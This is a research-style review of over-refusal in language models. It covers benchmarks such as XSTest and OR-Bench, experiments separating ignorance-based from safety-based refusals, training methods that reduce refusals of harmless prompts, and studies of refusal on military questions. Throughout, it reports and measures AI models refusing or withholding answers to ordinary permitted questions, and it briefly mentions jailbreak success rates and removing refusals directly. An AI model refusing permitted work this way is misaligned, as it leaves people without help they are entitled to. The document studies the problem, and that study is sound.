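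Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found an even weaker barrier in a one-billion-parameter language model. They removed the most heavily medical documents from its pretraining data, but it needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as a model pretrained on unfiltered data. Those tokens would fill roughly one book, which is too little to teach medicine. The model probably learned much of the vocabulary and style of medical papers, and some medical knowledge may have got past the filter. Predicting text is therefore a weaker test of knowledge than answering questions. When they also trained the model to predict medical text badly during pretraining, it needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, roughly 20 times as many.

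A filtered model can also use facts it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models scored nearly as well as the unfiltered one. They evidently could interpret the questions and lacked only the information. Preference data from the missing field could also supply that information, because the preferred answers contain facts.

### Refusals from ignorance and refusals for safety

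The examples so far have mostly shown ignorance and refusal in different models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared knowledge-based and safety-based refusals inside the same models. These categories correspond closely to the "cannot" and "should not" refusals of von Recum and colleagues.

The researchers wrote 213 sets of four matched questions. In each set, one question is unanswerable because it concerns something fictional or unverifiable, one is unsafe because it concerns a real but sensitive target, and the other two are near-copies that a model can properly answer. For example, a request for a phone number can fall into any of the four groups depending on whose number it is. The matching makes it less likely that differences in topic or wording explain the results. But they kept only sets on which all the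 models refused and answered the questions as intended, which excludes borderline cases. Recognising a made-up name is also easier than noticing that one doesn't know a real drug dose.

Son and colleagues tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma assistants with 7 to 9 billion parameters, before and after extra training in both kinds of refusal. They measured how each model's internal activity differed between an answerable question and its refused counterpart. The differences were similar for the two kinds of refusal, at 0.70 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 is identical. Frank had found almost no similarity between political and harmful prompts in most models, but the two studies' prompts and methods differed too much for a strict comparison.

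Son and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate unsafe questions from their safe counterparts using the model's internal activity. The same classifier separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained to separate unanswerable questions from answerable ones was only 58% to 63% accurate at separating unsafe questions from safe ones, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers think safety refusals rely more on a shared refusal mechanism, while refusals from ignorance rely more on a separate assessment of whether the question has an answer.

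The two kinds of refusal diverged most clearly in the last layers of computation before the model chooses a word. Activity linked to ignorance favoured words such as "presently", while activity linked to safety favoured words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Both favoured "sorry". Son and colleagues infer that the model decides to refuse before it selects a reason. In one example, strengthening the activity specific to one kind of refusal changed the reason the model gave. This also suggests that a stated reason is weak evidence about what a model knows.

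The order of training had a large effect. This table gives the share of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that each model refused.

| Extra training | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 35.3% | 82.8% |
| Refusing when ignorant | 59.6% | 54.8% | 68.6% |
| Safety | 12.4% | 20.4% | 79.6% |
| Refusing when ignorant, then safety | 15.2% | 18.2% | 32.4% |
| Safety, then refusing when ignorant | 74.8% | 65.8% | 84.2% |

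The models also gave fewer correct answers when safety training came first. Llama's score on trivia questions fell from 63.1% to 42.2%, Gemma's from 68.2% to 43.6%, and Qwen's by about four points. Son and colleagues conclude that safety training followed by training to admit ignorance can suppress answers broadly.

Their table suggests that the second stage, training to admit ignorance, did most of the harm. It sharply increased refusals of harmless prompts in Llama and Qwen, even without prior safety training. Safety training alone reduced these refusals in every model, probably because the safety data was designed to discourage over-refusal. It still seems to have contributed, because refusals were highest in all three models when safety training preceded training to admit ignorance. Gemma's starting figure is hard to believe, since it implies that the original model refused harmless prompts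 more often than unsafe ones from the same test.

Whichever stage caused the change, Llama's refusal rate on the trivia questions rose from 17.2% to 49.5%, and it answered many fewer of them correctly than before. Llama could therefore probably still answer some of the questions it newly claimed not to know. Part of the drop in correct answers may also reflect a real loss of ability, because Llama's score on a broad multiple-choice exam fell from 62.9% to 46.6%.

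### Telling a preference from a gap

Three checks on a model's answers help to separate a trained preference from a lack of knowledge.

| Check | Trained preference | Missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy once the model is willing to answer | Similar to its accuracy on comparable questions that it answers freely | Close to guessing |
| Repeated answers to the same question | The same correct details recur | Details change or contradict each other |
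| Neutral questions that need the same knowledge | Correct | Also wrong |

For the first check, the experimenter has to make the model willing without giving it any facts, for example by rewording the question. Suppose a model refuses 40 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and gets 20 right once it answers. Guessing alone would give about 10. If $k$ is the share of the questions to which it knows the answer, and it guesses the rest, then

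$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.5, \qquad k = \frac{1}{3}$$

The model probably knew the answers to about 13 of the 40 questions. Training it to answer all 40 would recover those 13 answers and add a few lucky correct guesses and about 20 wrong answers.

A high score is stronger evidence than a low one, because a model can't reliably produce correct, specific facts it never learned, but an intervention that removes refusals can damage what it did learn. Such damage may have occurred when Frank disabled Qwen3-8B's censorship.

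Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, used the second check to sort questions about pictures by whether the model knew the answer. They took ten answers to each question and counted the fact as known if at least seven were correct. The check requires a correct answer to compare with, because models can repeat the same mistake, as Qwen did with the official account of Uyghur policy. It also fails if the model refuses all ten times, so the first check has to be done before it.

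Song and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer the questions it knew and say "I don't know" to the others. After supervised fine-tuning, it answered only 34.4% of all test questions correctly, down from 45.8%, because it had begun to withhold answers it knew. Adding DPO, with correct answers preferred over refusals on known questions, raised this to 51.9%, which is some evidence that preference data can recover suppressed answers. But the model then said "I don't know" to only 5.5% of all questions, although it did not know the answers to 40%. Much of the gain in answering came from a general willingness to answer, even when the model was wrong.

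The third check avoids the refusal by using a neutral question, which must require the same knowledge. The untrained Hausa model failed this check because harmless prompts also required Hausa. If a medical model refuses to say how much paracetamol is dangerous, a researcher could ask it to check a prescription that exceeds the daily limit. If it spots the error and gives the correct limit, it has at least some of the knowledge needed for the refused answer. If it repeatedly approves the prescription, it may lack this knowledge, and training it to refuse less could lead it to recommend an unsafe dose.

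## Reducing over-refusal with small, targeted datasets

An assistant that refuses to say how to kill time at an airport almost certainly has the knowledge to answer, so easy questions like this are good for testing whether small, targeted datasets reduce refusal.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe questions that models may wrongly refuse. They cover ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games, definitions, history and the private details of fictional characters. To detect models that answer everything, it also includes 200 unsafe questions made by changing the safe ones as little as possible, such as turning "kill a Python process" into "kill a person".

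Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe questions outright and another 21.6% partially. In a partial refusal, it might decline to suggest harmful activities and then list ways to pass the time at an airport. It refused 24 of the 25 questions set in safe contexts such as games, but three of the 25 about public figures and places. GPT-4 refused 16 questions outright, and 13 of those were about fictional characters, including one about James Bond's social security number.

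Röttger and colleagues blame "lexical overfitting", meaning that models are too sensitive to particular words and phrases. The Llama figures come from a version with Meta's original system prompt, a standing instruction placed before every conversation. Without that prompt, outright refusals fell to 14%, with declines in all ten types, which suggests that something broader than sensitivity to particular words is also involved.

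### OR-Bench and recent refusal rates

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of such questions. A lightly restricted model wrote harmful prompts in ten categories, then rewrote each one into five that sounded risky but were harmless. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. The result was 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models refused.

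Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. A single general disposition to refuse could explain this, but so could the similarity of the prompts, since the harmless ones were rewrites of harmful ones. Newer models usually refused fewer harmless prompts than their predecessors. Later versions of GPT-3.5 also refused fewer harmful ones.

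*Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures for three small open models. OKTest is another set of harmless questions containing words that sound risky. The OR-Bench column appears to show results on the hard subset.

| Prompts refused | XSTest, safe | OKTest | OR-Bench | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.2% | 25.3% | 67.2% | 99.3% |
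| Gemma 2 9B | 17.6% | 27.3% | 78.7% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.0% | 9.7% | 30.6% | 99.4% |

Llama's over-refusal rate could be 5% or 67%, depending on the test. Cui and colleagues found that randomly chosen everyday prompts produce very few refusals, so neither figure is the rate an ordinary user would see. Large commercial assistants may also behave quite differently from these small models.

### More safety examples, more over-refusal

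An early explanation for over-refusal was that models were trained on too many safety examples. According to Cui and colleagues' summary, Federico Bianchi and colleagues found that adding such examples made models safer but also led them to reject safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) found the same trade-off in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions and between 50 and 1,000 of Bianchi's safety examples. Attempts to trick the model into harmful output succeeded about 58% of the time with no safety examples, 14% with 250 and 7% with 1,000. Most of the safety benefit came from the first few hundred examples, but the model refused noticeably more of XSTest's harmless questions as safety examples were added.

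Some of these examples also teach over-refusal directly. In one, the prompt is a question about the laws on store robberies in Kentucky, and the reply begins with "No" and warns that robbery is illegal. Choosing examples more carefully lowered the attack success rate. It was 20% with 150 refusals of harmful prompts, spread evenly over the types of harm, and 27% with 150 examples picked at random.

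### How harmless details become refusal triggers

Safety fine-tuning can teach a model to associate the harmless parts of a harmful request with refusal, even when the training examples are correctly labelled. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls these parts refusal triggers. It gives the example of someone who wants help making a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as genuine customers. Only the deception is harmful, but fine-tuning pairs the whole request with a refusal, including the mentions of making a video and endorsing a product, and the words "Can you help me".

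To isolate the triggers, they had GPT-4o list the harmless parts of each harmful training prompt and write a harmless request containing those parts. For example, a prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally. They kept a rewritten prompt only if GPT-4o answered it. GPT-4o also wrote looser versions, and the loosest was only about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

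The researchers then fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on harmful prompts paired with refusals and harmless prompts paired with answers. Its refusal rate rose from 3.6% to 71.4% on the rewritten prompts, and from 2.0% to 45.4% on the loosest versions, which were further from the training examples.

### 248 matched examples and 22,000 generic ones

The proposed remedy is to pair the rewritten prompts with helpful answers and add them to the safety fine-tuning data. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, the set of everyday instructions that also made Qwen more truthful about Chinese politics. They started from "uncensored" versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which rarely refused. The table averages their results over five sets of harmless prompts and three sets of harmful ones.

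| Model and harmless training data | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before safety training | 6.5% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3, 22,000 generic examples | 89.6% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3, 248 matched examples | 28.5% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5, before safety training | 3.9% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 22,000 generic examples | 67.5% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 248 matched examples | 28.5% | 3.2% |

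The matched examples led to far fewer refusals of harmless prompts than a generic set about 90 times as large, with a modest loss of safety. On everyday chat prompts, Llama refused 21% after training on the matched examples and 57% after training on Alpaca. The match had to be close, because almost all of this advantage disappeared when Xue and colleagues used versions that could omit just one detail, and Llama refused 55%.

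The models in this experiment refused little to begin with, and the matched examples limited how much over-refusal safety training added. The experiment therefore shows how to prevent over-refusal, not how to reduce it in a model that already has it. According to the paper, its method brought refusals below their starting level, but this happened in only two of 20 comparisons across all its experiments.

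The generic data also did suspiciously badly. After training on 22,000 ordinary answers, Llama refused 96% of school mathematics problems. By contrast, Kim and Kim's Llama model, trained on only four ordinary examples for every refusal, still answered about 40% of questions that sounded harmful. Xue and colleagues may have weighted refusals so heavily in training that the generic data could have little effect. With reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning, the gap between generic and matched data was smaller, with Llama refusing 34.9% of harmless prompts after training on generic data and 16.2% after training on matched data.

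### Preference pairs that favour answering

In *POROver*, Karaman, Zabir and colleagues (2024) come closer to testing the popular claim, because they used preference data on a model that already over-refused. They had fine-tuned this model, Llama-3.1-8B, for safety on replies written by GPT-4o. It then answered 57.6% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, compared with 11.1% when the safe replies came from the older GPT-3.5, but it needed more of GPT-4o's replies to become equally safe.

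To reduce the remaining refusals, they built preference pairs in three steps:

1. They gave the model prompts from OR-Bench, leaving out those reserved for testing.
2. GPT-4 Turbo identified the replies that refused, directly or indirectly. Each became the rejected response in a pair.
3. GPT-4o wrote eight replies to the same prompt. GPT-4 Turbo discarded any refusals, and a reward model chose the most helpful of the rest as the preferred response.

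Pairs like these could teach a model to answer everything, so Karaman and colleagues added pairs for harmful prompts. For each prompt, they took eight replies from GPT-4o and marked the safest as preferred and the least safe as rejected. They used only prompts for which a safety classifier rated some replies clearly safe and others clearly unsafe. The pairs came from pools of about 80,000 harmless and 20,000 harmful prompts, and the number of harmless prompts used depended on how often the model refused.

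After preference training, the model answered 82.1% of the harmless prompts, up from 57.6%, and its safety stayed about the same. Indirect refusals counted as refusals, so the model had not simply replaced its apologies with vague replies.

This is good evidence that preference data can reduce over-refusal. The rejected responses were the model's own refusals, so training lowered the probability of replies it was likely to give. But supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o's preferred answers might have worked too, so the before-and-after figures can't show whether the rejected responses were necessary.

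### Limiting the rise in the refusal margin

Chen, Hao and colleagues showed that training on harmful requests can raise the refusal margin on harmless ones, and proposed a training method called GOAL to counteract this.

GOAL first finds the ten main directions in which harmful examples push the model's parameters. When the model trains on a harmless question that sounds harmful, GOAL removes the part of the update that lies along those directions. The rest of the update still makes the correct answer more probable, and the paper shows that a small training step then changes the refusal margin less than it otherwise would. GOAL leaves updates from harmful examples unchanged, so the model can still learn to refuse. A second part of the method pushes the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts further apart.

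The training set has only 500 examples: 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 harmless ones that sound harmful. Those 100 come from XSTest, OR-Bench's hard subset and a similar collection. The researchers tested on other questions from the same sources and on two benchmarks not used in training, OKTest and CoCoNot. This table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | GOAL |
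|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, safe questions answered | 80.0% | 89.8% | 95.1% |
| OR-Bench hard prompts answered | 26.5% | 66.0% | 77.0% |
| OKTest questions answered | 76.0% | 92.3% | 97.0% |
| CoCoNot requests answered | 72.0% | 88.1% | 90.2% |
| Safety score on harmful requests | 96% | 96% | 96% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning on the 500 examples, and GOAL added a smaller amount. In Google's Gemma-7B, though, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the share of OR-Bench prompts answered from 62.3% to 58.1%, while GOAL raised it to 70.1%. The theory predicts cases like this, where the pull towards refusal outweighs the correct answers in the training data.

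The measured refusal rate also depends heavily on how refusals are counted. Before any further training, the GPT-5.1 judge found that Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to answer about 74% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. Xue and colleagues searched for stock refusal phrases and counted only 4.9% for what appears to be the same model. Different prompt formats and test questions may explain part of the gap, but a phrase search can also miss many replies that don't answer.

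### The wording of safety replies

Besides adding harmless examples, the data can be changed by rewriting the refusals. Kim and Kim deleted the apology and also tried several other wordings with Llama-3.1-8B. Compliance with harmful prompts stayed between 2% and 6% for all the versions below.

| Safety replies in the training data | XSTest, safe questions answered | OKTest answered |
|---|---|---|
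| Apology, then explanation | 39% | 41% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 44% | 46% |
| Apology only | 48% | 44% |
| One of 15 varied refusals, then explanation | 55% | 55% |
| Explanation, then apology | 60% | 54% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 60% |
| Explanation that names the harmful act | 80% | 72% |

The second row is the most surprising because "Thank you for asking!" contains no hint of refusal, yet it caused almost as much over-refusal as an apology. Much of the over-refusal therefore seems to come from starting every safety reply the same way. The model may easily learn to associate a fixed opening with superficial features of a prompt, and once it has produced that opening, the usual warning follows.

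The explanations worked best when they were specific. "Counterfeiting money is illegal" identifies the problem in the request, whereas "this kind of behaviour is illegal" could apply to anything. Specific explanations raised the share of XSTest questions that Mistral-7B answered from 49% to 83%, but its compliance with the two sets of harmful prompts also rose, from 1% to 6% on one and from 0% to 8% on the other.

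Kim and Kim then tested whether a model can link refusal to a single word. They used the explanation-only replies but added an apology wherever the prompt contained one chosen word, which affected about 51 of the 256 examples. They repeated this for five words and tested each model on 50 harmless questions per word. The last column shows the average result for the four models trained with apologies for a different word.

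| Harmless questions containing | Answered, no apologies in training | Answered, apologies for this word | Answered, apologies for another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "drug" | 80% | 70% | 83% |
| "kill" | 82% | 76% | 82.5% |
| "money" | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| "steal" | 64% | 52% | 65.5% |
| "shoot" | 88% | 72% | 88.5% |

For four of the words, the apologies reduced answers to questions containing that word and had almost no effect on the others, though the drop for "kill" was only three questions. The exception was "money". Its questions went unanswered more often whichever word was paired with the apologies, so some of the effect spread beyond the chosen word. Kim and Kim overlook this when they describe performance on the other words as comparable.

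### Judging the answer instead of the request

All of these remedies try to improve the decision about which requests to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes safe-completions, a method OpenAI used for GPT-5 that makes this decision less important.

Their example is a technical question about setting off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's earlier o3 model fully answered an innocent-sounding version but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information. GPT-5 declined to give the specifications even for the innocent-sounding version. Instead, it pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft a checklist of questions for a supplier.

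Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model to choose between a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one reward model then scores each reply for safety, $s$, and another for helpfulness, $h$, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s$$

Suppose a flat refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, giving a reward of 0.1. A complete but dangerous answer might score 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, giving a reward of 0. A safe general explanation with a helpfulness of 0.6 would earn 0.6. The reward therefore favors the most helpful safe reply, and refusing is no longer an easy way to earn a high reward.

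Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two otherwise similar models. Human reviewers judged both models' replies to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour, some of them harmless. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. In automated grading, its advantage in helpfulness was largest on malicious prompts and small on harmless prompts and those that could serve either a good or a bad purpose.

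Most of the measured benefit is therefore not a reduction in over-refusal. On malicious prompts, a reply can score higher by adding safety advice or suggesting an alternative, even if it withholds what the user asked for. Some of these replies resemble the referrals to official channels that Liu and colleagues classed as evasive. A model trained on safe-completions could refuse much less often and still answer a legitimate question only partly.

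### Learned associations and a general tendency

Much of this evidence suggests that models learn to link refusal to particular words and details. The keyword experiment produced such links on purpose, and the matched examples lost their advantage when they kept fewer details from the harmful prompts. In *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that verbs such as "kill" appear so often with refusals in training that the verb alone can prompt one. They found that when harmless questions contained such verbs, Qwen2.5-7B gave less weight to the noun that made the request innocent, such as "process". But increasing that weight did not solve the problem, so the low weight may be a symptom rather than the cause.

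Another method teaches a model to tell harmful prompts from harmless lookalikes before it learns to refuse. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way answered 71% of harmless OR-Bench prompts, compared with 34% after ordinary safety training. Its safety score was almost the same (0.94 compared with 0.95). If over-refusal came only from a general preference for withholding answers, reducing it this much should have lowered the safety score more.

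Word associations can't explain all over-refusal. School mathematics problems contain little that sounds harmful, yet Xue and colleagues' Llama model refused 96% of them after training on generic data. That looks like a general tendency to refuse, at least after heavy safety training. Removing Llama 2's system prompt also reduced refusals across every type of XSTest question, which suggests that this tendency adds to the effect of specific word associations.

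The mathematics result is also the best test of whether targeted data helps outside its own subject. With the 248 matched examples, Llama refused only 1% of the mathematics problems, and it refused 5.4% of database questions instead of 99.1%. The examples were harmless rewrites of harmful prompts, so they probably contained very little mathematics. Chen, Hao and colleagues tested transfer to OKTest and CoCoNot, and Karaman and colleagues tested it on XSTest after training on OR-Bench prompts. Those tests used new sources but mostly the same kind of question, so they are weaker evidence about new subjects.

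The training examples worked because they closely matched the prompts the model had learned to refuse, and they did not need to match the subject of the test questions. If the mathematics result holds up, the popular claim is therefore wrong about what makes data "targeted". To reduce refusals in medicine, a developer might do better with harmless versions of the medical prompts in the safety data than with a large collection of ordinary medical answers. None of the experiments in this group compared the two in a specialist field. They also did not train on harmless lookalikes from one OR-Bench category, such as violence, and measure refusals in another, such as privacy, which would show more directly how far the effect of a small dataset extends.

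## Military questions: domain training that left refusal unchanged

Soldiers need to know about explosives, ambushes and terrorist tactics, but assistants built for the public often refuse to discuss them. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a document in which the US Defense Department sought models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the department say that the final contract does not contain the phrase.

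FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, tested how often models refuse military questions. A model trained on 1.6 million military questions and answers refused about as often as the model it was built from, which does not fit well with the popular explanation of over-refusal.

The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, a veteran-founded company that builds models for the US military and benefits if rival models look unusable. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) reports that EdgeRunner has agreements with Special Operations Command and is working with the Navy. Citing a paper co-written by the company's founder, the article says that well-known models reject military commands about 98% of the time. That figure matches the highest refusal rate in the refusal paper, 98.2% for Amazon's Nova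 2 Lite. The median public model refused 64.6% of the questions, which the researchers had picked because models were likely to refuse them.

### The veterans' 221 questions

US Army veterans, chiefly one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions without AI help. Each question had to be realistic, common among soldiers and likely to provoke a refusal. The results therefore cover difficult cases, and models would presumably refuse less often across everything a soldier might ask. EdgeRunner keeps the questions private for security reasons, but US military personnel and civil servants can ask to audit them.

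FitzGerald and colleagues sorted the replies into five categories:

| Category | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Answer | Answered the question |
| Refusal | Said that it could not answer for reasons of safety or policy |
| Evasion | Gave only a generic reply or tried to change the subject |
| Lack of information | Declined because it did not know |
| Blank | Returned nothing, probably because a separate filter blocked the reply |

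A program first searched each reply for about 60 words and phrases that often appear in refusals, such as "I can't". If it found none, the reply counted as an answer. Otherwise, a judge model read the reply and chose a category. The researchers had tried using the judge alone, but it marked many full answers as refusals or evasions, apparently because the content triggered its own safety training.

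An evasive reply that contained none of the listed phrases would count as an answer. Such replies are probably rare, since the list includes words as common as "safe", "legal" and "never". Three judge models agreed on at least 98.6% of replies, but they could all make the same mistakes, and the researchers have not yet compared the judgments with human labels.

### From 66.7% answered to 1.5%

The researchers tested 31 public models, most of them released in 2025. This table shows eight of them, including the most and least willing.

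| Model (% of replies) | Answer | Refusal | Evasion | Lack of information | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1 | 41.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 12.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38.3 | 58.4 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6 | 83.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax M2 | 8.7 | 69.7 | 21.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
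| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 97.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Lack of knowledge can't explain this ranking. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, answered nine times as many questions as GPT-5.2, which almost certainly has more military knowledge. Grok 4.1 Fast answered far fewer questions when it reasoned first, and reasoning is unlikely to have made it less able to answer them. The developer seems to matter much more than model size. Every GPT-5 model tested and both of OpenAI's open models answered fewer than 5% of the questions, while all three sizes of Gemma 3 answered between 38% and 49%.

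Refusal also varies by military task. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that newer leading models seldom refused to identify people and targets in drone and satellite images. These models might still refuse many of the veterans' questions, because identifying objects in an image is a very different request from explaining a terrorist tactic.

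### The same refusals after military training

The results include two military models from EdgeRunner. EdgeRunner 20B is fine-tuned from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and EdgeRunner Medium is fine-tuned from Mistral Small 3.2, a model from the French company Mistral.

The company tested both on the veterans' questions and on two larger sets written by AI. Three models produced 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions, and gpt-oss-120b wrote 1,047 new questions on 62 military topics.

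| Questions answered | Veterans' questions | AI variations | New AI questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 3.0% | 22.1% | 4.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| EdgeRunner Medium | 63.7% | 85.9% | 67.5% |

The first two rows are the most useful comparison in the study, because they show the same model before and after military training. The answer rates are identical on two sets and 1.4 points apart on the third. The model refused 97% of the veterans' questions at the start, so its answer rate on them could have risen much further.

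An earlier paper, *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025), describes the training. The researchers used language models to turn military documents and websites into questions with answers, check them and discard the bad ones. The model was trained to imitate a single answer to each question. The paper describes no preference data and calls the aim "knowledge injection". It lists work on refusals as a next step, so the training was not an attempt to reduce them.

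Training of this kind can improve a model's answers without making it answer more often. A reply is correct only if the model answers and gets the answer right:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{answers}) \times P(\text{right}\mid\text{answers})$$

If a model answers 3% of questions and gets half of those right, 1.5% of its replies are correct. Training that raises its accuracy to 90% without changing how often it answers would increase that share only to 2.7%. Training that raises the answer rate to 60% without teaching the model anything new would increase it to 30%, assuming half the answers are still right.

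Knowledge data could still have made the model more willing as a side effect, since every example shows an assistant answering. Casademunt and colleagues saw something similar when everyday instructions made Qwen more truthful about Chinese politics. EdgeRunner's training used far more data, on the right subject, and had no such effect on refusals. There are several possible reasons:

- Most of the training questions probably did not sound dangerous. Examples based on a maintenance manual would give the model more practice at answering questions that it already answered.
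- The training used a different conversation format from the one the model used afterwards. Its habit of refusing may depend on the usual format, which the training hardly touched.
- The examples contained no reasoning. gpt-oss-20b reasons before it replies, and if it decides to refuse at that point, examples of finished answers may have little influence on the decision.

After more than 40 full training runs, FitzGerald and colleagues also chose the settings that least disturbed the model's existing reasoning. Those settings may have preserved its refusals too. The result shows that training on a large amount of domain knowledge can leave refusal unchanged, but training more aggressively on the same data might have changed it.

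It is also unclear how much the model learned, because the paper's military results do not include the untuned gpt-oss-20b. The trained model matched or beat GPT-5 in ten of twelve comparisons on four military tests, which suggests that it learned a good deal, but three of the tests had fewer than 450 questions, so fairly large differences could count as ties. If the training added little knowledge, it is less surprising that it did not affect refusals.

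### The missing Mistral score

EdgeRunner Medium answered 63.7% of the military questions, but the company reports no score for Mistral Small 3.2, the model it started from. Military training may have raised the answer rate a lot or barely at all, because the result could come from choosing a more permissive starting model. DeepSeek R1 answered 66.7% without any military tuning.

Tuning made no difference to refusals in the other pair, the only case where its effect is known. If EdgeRunner Medium was trained similarly, its tuning may not have reduced refusals much either. However, the refusal paper does not describe that training, which may have included examples intended to reduce refusals.

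An outside researcher could largely settle this by running Mistral Small 3.2, a public model, on the 1,047 AI-written questions that EdgeRunner has released. If it scored near EdgeRunner Medium's 67.5%, that would mean the tuning had contributed little. Results on this set correlate only moderately with results on the veterans' questions, but a large difference between the tuned and untuned models would still be strong evidence that the tuning had an effect.

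### Policy refusals and unanswerable questions

Responses to the veterans' questions almost never cited a lack of information, with the highest rate being 0.8%, for Claude 4.5 Opus. Refusals nearly always cited safety or policy. This and the ranking of the models suggest that policy, rather than a lack of information, caused most refusals.

The reason a model gives for refusing is still weak evidence about what it knows. Like Rathi and Radford's medical model, a military model could refuse a question that is also beyond its knowledge.

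Many of the AI-written questions can't be answered because they use invented terms or leave out essential details. One asks about the weaknesses of an aircraft carrier's electronic equipment without identifying the carrier. gpt-oss-120b refused 98.9% of this set on grounds of safety or policy and never said that it lacked information, although that would have been true for many of the questions.

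The benchmark also does not check whether answers are correct. Gemma 3 4B answered 58.4% of the same AI-written set and said it lacked information for only 1.1%. Some of its answers must have been made up, yet they count in its favour. DeepSeek R1's 66.7% on the veterans' questions also measures willingness to answer, and the share of useful answers could be much lower. To test whether models know the answers to questions they refuse, the company would need to grade answers against official doctrine, as it does in its other military tests.

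FitzGerald and colleagues found that directly removing refusals from EdgeRunner 20B raised the share of the veterans' questions it answered by 66.5 percentage points and lowered its performance on other military tasks by an average of 2%. Raising that share to 93% lowered performance by about 14%. The small initial loss suggests that much of the refusal is separate from the model's ability. The larger loss could mean that the remaining refusals are tied to that ability, or that the intervention was too crude to remove them without damaging it.

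### Preference data without refusals

EdgeRunner 20B was trained without preference data. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) used preference data about defence, but for a purpose other than reducing refusal. Hanwha Systems, a South Korean defence company, provided most of the funding, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

The researchers continued pretraining Qwen3-8B-Base on US military documents. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, followed by DPO on about 19,000 defence pairs and 273,000 general pairs from Tulu 3. In each defence pair, the preferred response was a good answer based on a source document. The rejected response was a fluent answer to the same question, deliberately made incomplete, too general, poorly supported or confused about some military detail. The researchers removed any pair whose rejected response contained refusal-style phrases.

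| Version of the model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Score for written answers (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 72.0% | 56.0 |
| After more pretraining | 78.5% | 60.7 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 85.1% | 63.5 |
| After DPO with general pairs only | 84.1% | 63.9 |
| After DPO with general and defence pairs | 86.0% | 64.5 |

Most of the improvement came before DPO. Including the defence pairs raised multiple-choice accuracy by about two points over general pairs alone, or 19 of 973 questions. This is modest evidence that preference data can improve a model's answers in a field, but Park and colleagues never measured refusals, so it doesn't show whether the data affected them.

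The phrase "domain preference data" therefore covers two quite different things, and neither is the same as the knowledge data that EdgeRunner used.

| Type of data | Example | Most direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge data | A question about vehicle maintenance with the answer from the manual | Better answers |
| Preferences about quality | The same question, with a complete answer preferred to a vague one | Better answers |
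| Preferences about willingness | A question about recognising a roadside bomb, with an answer preferred to a refusal | More answers |

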